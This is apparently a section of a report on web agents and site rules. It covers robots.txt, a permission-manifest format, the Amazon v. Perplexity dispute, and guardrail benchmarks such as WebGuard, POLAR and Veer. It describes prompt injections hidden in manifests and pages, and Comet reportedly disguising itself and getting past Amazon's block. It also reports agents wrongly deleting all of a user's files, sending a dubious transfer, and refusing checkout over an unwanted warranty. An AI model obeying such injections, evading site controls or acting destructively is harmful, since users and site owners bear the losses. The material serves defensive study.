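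Another objection is that the site's owner may not have meant the rule to cover AI assistants. A general rule for `*` may have been written years before they existed, by someone thinking only of search engines. This objection doesn't apply to a rule for `ChatGPT-User`, because an owner who writes one has this traffic in mind. OpenAI can still argue that the owner has no right to refuse the visit.

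The argument for the exemption is strongest when the user names the page, for instance by pasting a link, and weakest when the agent chooses it. OpenAI's and Google's policies exempt both cases. A developer could instead exempt only addresses the user supplied and follow robots.txt whenever the agent is looking for pages. Anthropic's policy for Claude-User follows robots.txt in both cases, so users can't get a summary of a page on a site that blocks the bot.

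Site owners who want to keep fetchers out have turned to blocking them. *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers* (Fox, 2026) advises owners to have the server refuse requests from these bots by name, because most user-triggered fetchers ignore robots.txt. PPC Land reports that since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked bots that act for users from pages with advertisements on newly added sites. Blocking by name works only if the agent gives its real name. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the company adds a cryptographic signature to requests from one of its cloud browsers so that sites can verify where they came from. An agent that identifies itself is therefore easier to block than one that passes as a person, which gives developers a reason not to identify their agents.

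### From reading pages to taking actions

The record suggests that bots follow voluntary rules when they lose little by obeying and a known company's reputation is at stake. On three other Duke sites, robots.txt excluded only error pages and secure areas, which few bots have any reason to visit, and Kim and colleagues found that every bot complied. When the rules blocked useful pages, several bots from large companies still complied, but anonymous headless browsers almost never did.

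Public pressure can strengthen such rules. In October 2026, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft pledged to support a shared robots.txt signal against using a site's content for AI training (Moon, 2026, *Google joins OpenAI and Anthropic in promising new scraping controls*). Fox expects the standard in early 2027. A company that honours the signal loses some training data, but its product still works. The companies have reached no similar agreement about bans on live visits. If a company honoured every such ban, its assistant would sometimes have to tell a user that it can't open a page.

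Companies' promises to obey robots.txt don't depend only on how much access they would lose. Anthropic has kept its promise for Claude-User even though a quarter of the North American sites in TollBit's data disallow the bot. OpenAI withdrew a similar promise for a bot that more sites block than any other of its kind. It's unclear whether OpenAI did so because of the blocking, but the withdrawal shows that a company can end a voluntary commitment by editing a web page.

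These results apply only partly to actions, since all of the studies measured page fetches. If a site asked agents not to place orders without their user's approval, most developers of well-known agents would probably comply, because they don't want unwanted orders either. The Duke results suggest that far fewer would comply if the site asked agents not to compare its prices with a competitor's, or to show users an advertisement before every purchase.

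Actions also require stricter compliance than reading. SemrushBot, which collects data for a marketing company, scored 0.993 under Duke's full ban, so about seven in every 1,000 of its requests broke the rule. For a site that wants less traffic, that is close to perfect. If an agent placed seven unauthorised orders in every 1,000 attempts, the shop and its customers would have to undo each one, which might not always be possible.

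Robots.txt can still help an agent judge whether a link is harmless. Google's Illyes advised site owners to list addresses such as "add to cart" in the file, so a disallowed link is more likely than others to change something. Suppose a site has 1,000 links, of which 10 change something, and its owner disallows six of those 10 along with 50 ordinary links. A disallowed link then has about an 11% chance of changing something (6 ÷ 56), compared with 1% for all links and about 0.4% for allowed links (4 ÷ 944).

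The agent should therefore check a disallowed link more carefully before following it, even if its developer thinks robots.txt doesn't apply to visits a user requested. It should give much less weight to a link being allowed. In this example, the file omits four of the 10 links that change something, and a site whose owner had never heard of robots.txt would disallow none of them.

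## What weight should a website's own rules for agents carry?

A site owner can use robots.txt to keep bots away from an address, but not to let agents fill a cart while requiring a person to place the order. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that sites state such rules in a permission manifest, a file named agent-permissions.json that specifies which interactions agents may perform and on what conditions.

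The main question about hints was whether the site's labels were accurate, but a manifest also raises a question of authority. The shop owns the service, so it has some say over who uses it and how, but it doesn't own the user's money or speak for the user.

### How agent-permissions.json works

The owner puts the file at `/.well-known/agent-permissions.json`. An individual page can link to its own version, which overrides the site-wide file, so an agent has to check each page it opens. For example, a shop might set stricter rules for its checkout than for its catalogue.

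The file has two mandatory fields. `metadata` holds the version of the format, the date of the last update and the author. `resource_rules` holds the rules for elements of the page, such as buttons and forms. Each rule has three parts:

- The verb is the kind of interaction, such as `read_content`, `click_element` or `submit_form`.
- The selector picks out the elements the rule covers, in the CSS notation that web designers already use. `#post` means the element with the ID "post", and `.no-agent` means every element in the class "no-agent".
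- The `allowed` flag is true or false.

An owner can attach modifiers to a rule. `rate_limit` caps the number of actions in a period, and `human_in_the_loop` requires a person to confirm the action. Other modifiers can limit how many actions happen at once or restrict actions to certain times of day.

Two further fields are optional. `action_guidelines` covers behaviour that isn't tied to a single button. Each guideline combines a directive, such as MUST or SHOULD NOT, with a plain-language description. One example from Marro and colleagues forbids agents to send direct messages to users, but lets them message the site's administrators. The `api` field points to OpenAPI files, MCP servers and similar interfaces that offer the same functions as the page. Marro and colleagues recommend that agents use these where they exist, because they are less error-prone than operating buttons.

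Other proposals cover how AI systems read and use a site's content, rather than what an agent may click or submit. llms.txt gives language models a short guide to a site, with links to simplified versions of its main pages. ai.txt lets an owner attach rules about uses such as training, indexing and summarising to particular pages or elements. The IETF's AIPREF working group is developing signals for how AI companies may use a site's content.

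### A manifest for a sock shop

Suppose a small shop is happy for agents to fill carts, but wants a person to approve every order and wants only people to write reviews. Its manifest might look like this:

```
{
  "metadata": {
    "schema_version": "1.0.0",
    "last_updated": "2026-12-01",
    "author": "Example Socks"
  },
  "resource_rules": [
    { "verb": "click_element",
      "selector": ".add-to-cart",
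      "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": {
        "rate_limit": { "max_requests": 30, "window_seconds": 3600 }
      } },
    { "verb": "click_element",
      "selector": "#place-order",
      "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } },
    { "verb": "submit_form",
      "selector": "#checkout-form",
      "allowed": true,
      "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } },
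    { "verb": "submit_form",
      "selector": "#review-form",
      "allowed": false }
  ],
  "action_guidelines": [
    { "directive": "MUST NOT",
      "description": "Buy limited-edition socks for resale." }
  ],
  "api": [
    { "type": "mcp",
      "endpoint": "https://socks.example/mcp",
      "description": "Catalogue search and cart" }
  ]
}
```

Suppose a user asks an agent that doesn't support MCP to order two pairs of wool socks. The agent's software downloads the manifest and finds the MCP server, but the agent has to use the page instead. It clicks "Add to cart" twice, which uses two of the 30 clicks it is allowed that hour. When it tries to click "Place order", the software shows the user the order and lets the click through only if the user approves. If the agent later tries to post a review, the software blocks it.

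The manifest has two rules for placing the order because a person can often submit a form by pressing Enter in a text box. If the shop had restricted only clicks on the button, an agent could have submitted it from the keyboard without breaking any rule.

### What software can enforce and what the model has to read

Most browsing agents control the browser through a driver, a separate program that carries out clicks and keystrokes. The driver can check each action against the resource rules before performing it. Marro and colleagues have written a Python library that does this. Because ordinary code makes the check, a model that misreads the page or follows a prompt injection still can't click a forbidden button through that driver.

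No driver can enforce the guideline about resale, because no driver can tell whether socks are for resale. The developer has to show the guideline to the model and hope that the model applies it sensibly. An order for two pairs of wool socks poses no problem, but if the user wants 40 limited-edition pairs, the model has to guess the reason or ask. Marro and colleagues accept that a developer can't guarantee compliance with guidelines of this kind.

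Even the mechanical part has gaps. If a designer renames the order button `#buy-now`, the old rule no longer matches anything, and the driver lets the click through unless the form rule catches it. Resource rules cover only HTML elements, so the shop would have to require approval separately for a `complete_checkout` tool that the page offers through WebMCP or that the shop offers on its MCP server. If each agent counts only its own clicks, a rate limit doesn't cap the total, and 10,000 agents could make 300,000 clicks an hour without any of them exceeding the limit.

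The check also runs on the agent's side, so it protects the shop from a well-meaning agent's mistakes but not from a developer who removes it. The shop can see how fast a visitor clicks and whether it interacts with a forbidden form, but not whether a person approved the order, because an approved click and an unapproved one produce the same request.

### Why sites and developers might take part

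Marro and colleagues left enforcement out of the format so that a small site could adopt it by publishing one file. They argue that both sites and developers would gain from it. Many sites now block all automated visitors because they can't tell useful agents from harmful ones. With a manifest, a site could admit agents that follow its rules and concentrate on blocking the others. Developers who supported the file would run into fewer blocks and CAPTCHAs, and could promise their customers a more reliable product.

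This exchange works only if a site can recognise agents that comply, which usually requires them to identify themselves. A site could also run a crude test by forbidding agents to press a button that no customer would press, then watching which visitors press it.

Marro and colleagues expect the file to suit shops, booking services, government portals and document archives, which benefit when a visitor completes a task. They think it suits sites that depend on advertising less well, because even an agent that follows the rules doesn't look at advertisements. Past compliance with robots.txt supports this distinction, since bots complied most reliably when they gave up little by doing so.

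Adoption depends largely on the people who maintain the popular tools for building agents. If those tools check manifests by default, a developer has to deliberately choose to ignore them. Besides the library, Marro and colleagues have built a program that crawls a site and turns instructions such as "don't let agents register an account" into a manifest. These prototypes show that manifests are easy to write and read, but not that sites and developers want them.

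The guidelines are risky for agents because a malicious site can hide a prompt injection in them. Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the whole manifest as untrusted input, keep it separate from the user's instructions, and limit which parts can influence critical actions. An agent can still respect an untrusted manifest if the developer lets it restrict what the agent was already going to do, but never add to the agent's task. Obeying "MUST NOT write reviews" then requires almost no trust in the site. The agent should treat "MUST enter the customer's phone number before browsing" as a stranger's request for personal data, even though it appears in an official-looking file.

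### Two permissions

An agent that acts on a website may need permission from both the user and the site, and neither can give permission on the other's behalf. The user can permit the agent to act in their name, spend their money and disclose their details, while the site can permit it to use the service.

| | The site permits the action | The site refuses the action |
|---|---|---|
| The user has agreed | Act within both sets of limits | Don't act, and tell the user why |
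| The user hasn't agreed | Don't act without asking the user | Don't act |

When a user and a website both allow an agent to act but set different limits, the agent should stay within the narrower ones. If the user has given standing permission for any purchase under $40 but a sock shop requires a person to approve each order, the agent should stop for approval of a $12 order, even though the user has already allowed it. The agent should also stop if the shop accepts orders from agents but the user wants to see each one first.

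A site's invitation to take an action doesn't replace the user's agreement. A shop profits from each purchase and has reason to permit as many as possible, but the user bears the consequences. If an invitation counted as consent, any shop could authorise itself to charge every visitor whose agent had access to a card. The same applies to actions that cost nothing. Moltbook's skill file invites every agent to register, but an agent that does so without its user's agreement has opened an account in someone else's name.

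Prompt injection can lead an agent to act without permission from either its user or the website. For example, a recipe page might contain hidden instructions to advertise a product on a forum where the user has an account but the rules forbid bots. An agent that traced each planned action back to a request from its user would stop before it needed to read the forum's rules.

Many sites have no rules for agents, which should not be read as either permission or refusal. On these sites, an agent can reasonably assume that it may use what the site plainly offers the public at about a person's pace, such as by searching a catalogue or buying one pair of socks. This assumption is much weaker for actions that affect other people, such as posting reviews or reserving 20 restaurant tables to keep the user's options open.

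The remaining case, where the user agrees and the site refuses, is the most disputed. The user could do the same thing by hand, so the refusal can look like an attempt to dictate which software a customer uses. But the site provided the user's account on terms the user accepted, and a user can't pass on more access than the site gave them.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

A dispute of this kind reached the US courts in November 2025, when Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. Users can tell the Assistant to find a product on Amazon and buy it through their own accounts.

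According to the federal appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store. Comet did not announce when its agent was active, so Amazon couldn't easily block it. In a letter before the lawsuit, Amazon (2025) wrote that Comet had presented itself as Google Chrome. Amazon found a way to block the agent in August 2025, and by Amazon's account, Perplexity released a version within 24 hours that got around the block. The companies dispute whether Perplexity did so knowingly.

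Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and on a similar California law. The CFAA forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. Amazon argued in its complaint that a trespass is no less unlawful because it "involves code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in Insurance Journal, 2025). Perplexity accused Amazon of bullying and said the demand threatened users' freedom to choose their own assistant.

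Amazon had a helpful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a service that combined people's contacts from several social networks, and its users had willingly shared their Facebook logins. The same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, held that Facebook could still revoke the company's access, as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains. Once Facebook sent a letter telling Power Ventures to stop, further access broke the law.

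In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains one side while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". According to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026), the Ninth Circuit suspended the order on the day it was due to take effect.

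On appeal, the companies argued mainly about who was accessing Amazon's computers. The Assistant takes screenshots in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on what to do next. Perplexity pointed out that its servers never contacted Amazon's. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser filling in a customer's address at checkout, and argued that the software had no intent beyond its user's. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't shop by itself, and that the access was Perplexity's because Perplexity's servers determined each step.

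The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction against Perplexity on 4 August 2026. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Judge Milan Smith wrote for the panel that the user accesses Amazon's computers and the Assistant is a tool for doing so. The panel distinguished *Power Ventures* partly because the court there had assumed without discussion that the company accessed Facebook. It also noted that courts must read an ambiguous criminal law narrowly. If Perplexity was illegally accessing Amazon's computers, customers who used Comet might be guilty of helping, and the panel doubted that Congress had meant to make them criminals.

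The panel found Amazon's evidence of harm weak too. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, but Smith considered this harm abstract. It was also unclear how much customers would blame the Assistant for a worse shopping experience, since they had chosen to use it. Only one of the security risks that Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

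Kieran McCarthy welcomed the result. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) said he had earlier called Chesney's ruling granting the original injunction "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court turned down Amazon's latest request and left the August ruling in place, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

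The case has gone back to the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law rather than hacking law. Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. That accusation could matter because the panel limited its decision to the evidence before it and left open whether Perplexity might control the Assistant so closely that the access became Perplexity's own.

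### What the ruling leaves open

Developers shouldn't read the August decision as giving them a right to ignore a site's refusal. Smith wrote that it created no new legal regime for agents and did not settle whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways. A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

The panel's reasoning may also depend on where the agent runs. Comet runs on the user's computer, and the panel stressed that only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. Some agents run the browser in the developer's data centre, so the developer's machines contact the shop directly. A court could treat such an agent differently even if it did the same shopping.

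Amazon has meanwhile kept blocking agents by technical means. On 20 September it began to block Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Constantin reports that Amazon said Muse didn't identify itself and seemed to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.

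Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits an assistant marketed as a way to shop at particular stores. It fits less well when one customer tells a general-purpose browser to reorder printer ink, and Perplexity's comparison with Safari is closer to that case. Comet and Muse have features of both kinds of product, which may be why each company finds its own analogy obvious.

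Perplexity suspects a commercial motive. It told the court that agents "don't have eyeballs" to see Amazon's advertising, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*, which puts Amazon's advertising revenue at about $68.6 billion in 2025. Amazon disputes that advertising was the reason and says it was worried about a worse shopping experience, FindLaw reports. Either way, the revenue figure complicates the prediction by Marro and colleagues that online shops will welcome agents, because a shop that also sells advertising loses a chance to show it when a customer's agent goes straight to the product. Amazon has also launched its own shopping agents.

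### How far a site's authority reaches

A site's rules should carry most weight when they concern the use of its own service. If a shop limits how fast agents click, or wants a person to approve each order, obeying takes the user a little time, whereas the shop would have to handle the extra load or returns if the agent disobeyed. An agent should follow such rules by default, without asking whether the shop has a good reason.

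The shop has no comparable authority outside its own site. A guideline such as "MUST NOT compare our prices with other shops" concerns the user's decision about where to spend money. An agent can disregard it and still respect the shop's limits on how agents collect the prices.

Some rules concern the site's service but work against its customers. A streaming company might let agents upgrade a subscription but forbid them to cancel one. The agent shouldn't get around the rule by pretending to be a person, or give up on the task. It can open the cancellation page, explain that the company accepts cancellations only from people, and let the user press the button. This usually takes the user a minute or two and defeats the purpose of the rule.

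Some users rely on an agent because they can't operate the page themselves, for example when it doesn't work with a screen reader. Handing the page over to them doesn't help, so a ban on agents shuts them out of the service entirely. In these cases the agent's developer has much better grounds for contesting the refusal, and can do so openly by asking for an exception or going to court.

Perplexity's supporters could object that identifying an agent only makes it easier to block, so a dominant shop could refuse agents to protect its advertising and its own agents. This is a real drawback of compliance. But the developer has a commercial interest too, and if it disguises its agent, it decides the dispute in its own favour. The disguise also prevents the site from admitting careful agents while excluding careless ones.

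Disguise can also expose the user to a risk they haven't accepted. Suppose an agent saves its user 15 minutes per order, and one in 500 orders placed against a shop's terms leads the shop to close the account. If replacing the account takes 10 hours, the expected loss is 1.2 minutes per order, and many users would take the chance. But if the user runs a business through the account and would lose 200 hours of work, the expected loss is 24 minutes, more than the agent saves. The developer usually doesn't know which kind of user it has, so it should tell users about the shop's refusal before they send an agent there.

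## How well can an agent judge consequences for itself?

An agent often reaches a button that no manifest or hint describes and whose request method is hidden until the click. The agent then has to predict from the page what the click will do. Many developers give part of this job to a guardrail, a separate check that assesses each proposed action before the agent carries it out. A guardrail can be a few lines of ordinary code or a second language model.

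### WebGuard's 2025 baseline

*WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models predict the consequences of actions on live websites. The researchers collected 4,939 actions from 193 sites. Each annotator started at a site's homepage and had up to an hour to find every action that changes state. Annotators first completed any prerequisite steps, such as filling in a form before recording its "Submit" button. They carried out an action only if they couldn't otherwise judge its risk, and could then revise the label. Anything they left unmarked on a page counted as safe. Three reviewers checked the results.

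| Level | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Trivial effects that change no state and that the user can undo at once | Typing a review without submitting it |
| LOW | Minor, reversible consequences for the user alone | Adding an item to a cart |
| HIGH | Significant or irreversible consequences, which may affect others or carry legal, financial or ethical risks | Posting a public review |

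The levels describe what an action does, regardless of whether the user wants it, so posting a review is HIGH even if the user dictated every word.

Each model received the page, the proposed action and the definitions, and had to choose a level. The page was either a screenshot or an accessibility tree, the text outline that screen readers use. The best general models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, chose the right level about 60% of the time.

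Recall on HIGH actions, the share of them that a model labels HIGH, matters more for safety, and it was below 60% for most models. With text input, o3 correctly labelled between 26% and 47% of HIGH actions, depending on the test set. GPT-4o-mini did better with screenshots, at 64% to 80%, but it correctly labelled at most 22% of LOW actions. It probably labelled many harmless-looking changes HIGH, so an agent relying on it would stop for changes to carts and language settings as well as for purchases.

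The models that reasoned at length before answering were more accurate overall, but they tended to miss more of the HIGH actions.

The models also overestimated the consequences of some actions. They labelled intermediate steps of a US passport application HIGH, although nothing happens until the applicant submits the form. They did the same with a "Checkout" button that only opened the next page. A model that relies only on a button's text can't distinguish this one from a button that charges the card.

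Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 1,982 of the labelled actions, which raised its accuracy from 37% to 80% and its recall on HIGH actions from 20% to 76%. The gain was smaller on unfamiliar kinds of site. Recall was 90% on new sites in domains the model had trained on, but only 67% on social and entertainment sites, which were absent from the training data.

Recall of 76% is too low for an agent to rely on the guardrail alone. In the earlier example of a non-refundable booking, the agent started from a 5% chance of harm and should have asked the user whenever the chance was above 0.2%. Suppose a guardrail catches 76% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If it raises no alarm, the chance of harm falls to about 1.3%, which is still more than six times the limit. Getting the chance down to 0.2% would require catching about 96% of harmful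 actions. Zheng and colleagues set a similar standard, since even a guardrail with 95% recall would miss one risky action in 20.

False alarms would also be more of a nuisance in daily use than in the dataset, where about 22% of the actions are HIGH and about 81% of this guardrail's alarms would be correct. If only 2% of an agent's actions were HIGH, about 24% of its alarms would be correct, and the user would soon learn to dismiss them.

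### Results with later models

Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested in WebGuard, so its figures are a baseline and don't describe current agents. Later studies have used different tests, so the improvement is hard to measure directly.

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested guardrails for agents that operate a desktop computer. Each guardrail received the user's instruction, the current screen and a proposed action, and classified the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The best guardrail classified 79.9% of 324 actions correctly.

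The same guardrail made little difference when an agent carried out whole tasks. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan gave an agent ordinary instructions but changed the computer's files or settings so that an easy route to the goal would cause damage, while a safe route remained open. Without a guardrail, the agent completed 28 of 45 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With the best guardrail, it completed 28 safely and 15 unsafely.

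This may be partly because the isolated actions were easier to judge. Of the 128 unsafe examples, 88 came from a model that the researchers had told to propose something unsafe. Only 21 came from runs of the altered tasks, and the guardrails did much worse on actions from those runs. An agent's real mistakes usually look like sensible steps towards the goal, so a high score on obvious dangers can be misleading.

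A guardrail may do better if it accumulates weak signs of danger over several steps instead of judging each action separately. *DreamGuard* (2026) describes such a guardrail. With GPT-5.1 as the agent, it reached a safety rate of 72.9% and a utility rate of 90.4%. No other guardrail in the comparison had a higher safety rate, but the result is well short of the reliability that payments require.

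Recent models can also fail to stop when the instruction itself looks wrong. In one case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), an instruction began with archiving a single file and ended with permanently deleting everything in the documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash deleted it all, including the archive it had just made. In another, GPT-5.1 and two other models sent a bank transfer that they should have questioned, and one of them entered the recipient as "IRS Tax Department". These are selected failures, so they don't show how often such failures happen. In both cases the outcome was easy to predict, but the models didn't treat it as a reason to pause.

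### Asking whether there is a way back

A developer can also ask the agent a narrower question, whether it could return to where it was. *WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that tries several routes through a website and backs out of the ones that fail. To back out, it has to know which of its actions left a lasting change.

WebOperator separates temporary state from persistent state. Temporary state includes the open page's contents, the scroll position and the open tabs. Persistent state includes server data, cookies and other data the browser stores. Scrolling or opening a menu changes only temporary state. Dihan and colleagues call any action that changes persistent state "destructive", even if it only adds something, so the term covers more than MCP's `destructiveHint`.

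Before each action, ordinary code applies a few rules:

- If the user isn't signed in, no action counts as destructive.
- Clicking a link is safe. Clicking a button may be destructive, unless its label suggests something harmless such as "back" or "search", or it only opens a pop-up.
- Pressing Enter after filling in a field may be destructive, because it often submits a form.

WebOperator generally postpones the actions it has flagged while it explores safer ones. When it carries out a flagged action, it watches the browser's requests. A POST, PUT, PATCH or DELETE request confirms that the action was destructive. The agent then discards its record of earlier pages, since they may no longer match the site, and continues from the current page.

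To return to an earlier page, the agent opens a second tab, repeats the steps that led there and compares each page with a stored copy. If something important has changed, it abandons the attempt and leaves the original tab unchanged.

WebOperator's second check classed only about 37% of the actions flagged in advance as destructive. But that check relies on the request method, so a search sent by POST counts as destructive, while a "delete this" link that works by GET passes both checks. The 37% therefore doesn't measure how many flagged actions changed something, and it leaves out any changes that both checks missed. The rule about signed-out users also has a gap, because many shops let guests place orders.

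Dihan and colleagues measured how many tasks the agent completed, but not how many accidents it avoided. With GPT-4o, WebOperator completed 54.6% of 812 tasks on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. On a smaller set of 155 tasks, adding the checks for destructive actions and a faster way of backing out left the success rate at 51.6%. The rate rose to 58.7% when the agent also used the checks to decide what to try first. A browsing agent should compare and explore while everything is still reversible, and leave the step it can't undo until the end.

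Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, went further and blocked actions that have no known undo. For each tool that changes something, a person records in advance which other tool would reverse it and what would be lost. Each undo step *u* then gets a score φ(*u*) between 0 and 1. An exact reversal scores as high as the author's confidence in it, a partial one loses points for the loss, and an irreversible action scores 0. A sequence π is only as reversible as its weakest step:

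φ(π) = min φ(*u*), over all steps *u* in π

POLAR blocks any action that scores below 0.80. Suppose that cancelling a flight refunds everything except a fee, and the author sets the loss at 0.3. Even with full confidence, the score is 1 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.7, so POLAR blocks the booking.

Kang and colleagues tried this with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks. The average score rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. Four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points on the airline tasks. The strongest model's score fell from 0.66 to 0.54 on the airline tasks and from 0.38 to 0.17 on the retail tasks.

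Kang and colleagues caution that these scores don't directly measure prevented harm, and that the gains may come from blocking more actions in general rather than from the undo records.

The losses may occur partly because people often want things they can't undo. A customer who asks for a non-refundable ticket has accepted that it is non-refundable, and an agent that refuses to buy it has failed. The agent should still check the details first, because the purchase can't be undone. The method also needs someone to write undo records for every tool, which is practical for a few large services but not for a shop the agent has never visited.

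### When the right action has the wrong consequence

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a laptop, and the shop has added a warranty to the cart without being asked. Clicking "Checkout" is the correct next step, but it also buys the warranty. A guardrail that checks only whether the click fits the task will allow it.

Preselected extras are one kind of dark pattern, an interface design that steers people towards choices they might not otherwise make. *Before Acting, Change the State* (Yang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) summarises two studies from 2026 that measured how often such designs mislead web agents. Ersoy and colleagues tested six agents on the TrickyArena benchmark and found that individual dark patterns succeeded 41% of the time on average. Cuvin and colleagues found undesirable outcomes in more than 70% of tasks in their DECEPTICON benchmark.

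How often dark patterns succeed depends heavily on which designs a test includes. When Yang and colleagues tested an undefended GPT-5.6-Luna agent on TrickyArena with one dark pattern at a time, the pattern succeeded in 26 of 88 cases, or about 30%. The agent never fell for 15 of the 22 designs and fell for five every time. Those five included cookie choices, complicated settings and terms of service, where the easiest way for the agent to finish its task was to accept whatever the site proposed.

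Yang and colleagues built a defence called Veer, which corrects the page before the agent acts. It works in five steps:

1. Veer extracts from the user's original request what the user has authorised. Each permission must quote words from the request, and nothing on a website can add to the list.
2. When the agent proposes an action, Veer uses the current page and its record of earlier pages to predict what the action would commit the user to.
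3. If the evidence is unclear, it looks for more. If the consequence goes beyond what the user authorised, it specifies what to change, what the page should look like afterwards and what to leave alone.
4. It plans the whole correction before touching the page, for instance turning off two data-sharing switches and then pressing "Save".
5. It carries out the plan, checks the page after each step and makes a new plan if the result is not what it expected. Then it returns control to the agent.

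In one test, the user wanted the date of their last flu shot. The agent was about to consent to broad sharing of health data, which the task didn't require. Veer declined, and the agent then found the date.

The table compares the agent with and without Veer, and both versions use GPT-5.6-Luna. A safe completion means the agent finished the task and no dark pattern succeeded. WebDecept is a set of shopping tasks.

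| Test | Cases | Dark pattern succeeded, without Veer | With Veer | Safe completion, without Veer | With Veer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrickyArena, one dark pattern | 88 | 29.5% | 4.5% | 60.2% | 85.2% |
| TrickyArena, two to four dark patterns | 68 | 54.4% | 14.7% | 38.2% | 67.6% |
| WebDecept | 315 | 37.5% | 0.3% | 28.6% | 41.0% |

The clearest result comes from a WebDecept scenario in which the shop slips a donation into the cart. The donation got past the undefended agent in 37 of 45 cases, and past Veer in none. SafePred, a defence that predicts an action's consequences and tells the agent to replan if they look risky, missed it in 39.

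Correcting the page mattered more than spotting the problem. When Yang and colleagues made Veer block the action instead of correcting the page, safe completions on the 88 single-pattern cases fell from 85.2% to 50.0%. In most of the lost cases, the agent did no harm but didn't finish the task. For example, an agent might refuse to check out because of a warranty, leaving the shopper without a laptop.

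The low completion rate on WebDecept is partly due to the benchmark's design. The benchmark specifies no safe way to finish two of its seven scenarios, a misleading redirect and a price that changes before payment. In the other five, Veer completed 57.3% of the tasks safely, compared with 40.0% for the undefended agent, and no dark pattern succeeded.

Veer can't correct a consequence it can't observe, such as a subscription that a shop's server adds after the order without mentioning it on any page. It also needs a control that reverses the choice, which some sites don't provide. Veer failed in all three attempts on one confusing news site design, as did every other defence in the comparison. Results also varied with the model. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash in place of GPT-5.6-Luna, the safe completion rate on the single-pattern cases was 68.2%.

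Some of the corrections also have lasting effects. Suppose a user turned on activity tracking months ago because they like the recommendations. If Veer finds the switch on and the user didn't mention tracking in their request, it might turn tracking off and save the change. A developer could reduce this risk by limiting corrections to choices in the current transaction, such as items in the cart, and leaving account settings to the user.

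### Chrome's checks outside the planning model

Veer has to read the page to find the warranty, and a malicious page can contain text meant to mislead any model that reads it. Google's Chrome team made a different trade-off. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two checks that run outside the planning model, which reads web pages and chooses the agent's next action.

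The User Alignment Critic, built with Gemini, is the kind of critic Google describes in its security advice. It receives only metadata about each proposed action, so a page can't give it instructions directly. If it rejects an action, it sends feedback to the planning model, which tries again. After repeated failures, the planning model can return control to the user.

This design works well when a task has been hijacked. Suppose a user asks for a pair of socks, and hidden text in a product review causes the planning model to propose emailing the user's address to a stranger. The critic receives the proposal but not the hidden text, and it has an obvious reason to veto an email during a task about socks.

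The critic is much weaker when the harmful action resembles the requested one. A click on "Checkout" fits a request to buy a laptop whether or not the cart contains a warranty. The critic could detect the warranty only if the metadata included the cart's contents, and Parker doesn't list what the metadata contains. Similarly, if a seller's page leads the planning model to rate the most expensive socks as the best value, the critic receives a proposal to add socks to the cart, which is what the user asked for.

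Chrome's other check limits the origins on which the agent can act. An origin is roughly one website, identified by its protocol, domain and port. For each task, a gating function that is not exposed to untrusted web content sorts the relevant origins into two sets. The agent may read content from read-only origins, and may also click and type on read-writable ones.

If a user wants the ingredients for a curry, the recipe site could be read-only and the grocery shop read-writable. The user's bank would be neither. Even if the recipe page took complete control of the planning model, the agent couldn't open the bank's site and make a transfer, and the grocery shop would be the only site it could send what it had read to. Chrome also limits the web addresses that the model generates to known, public ones, because an attacker could otherwise make the model hide private data in an address.

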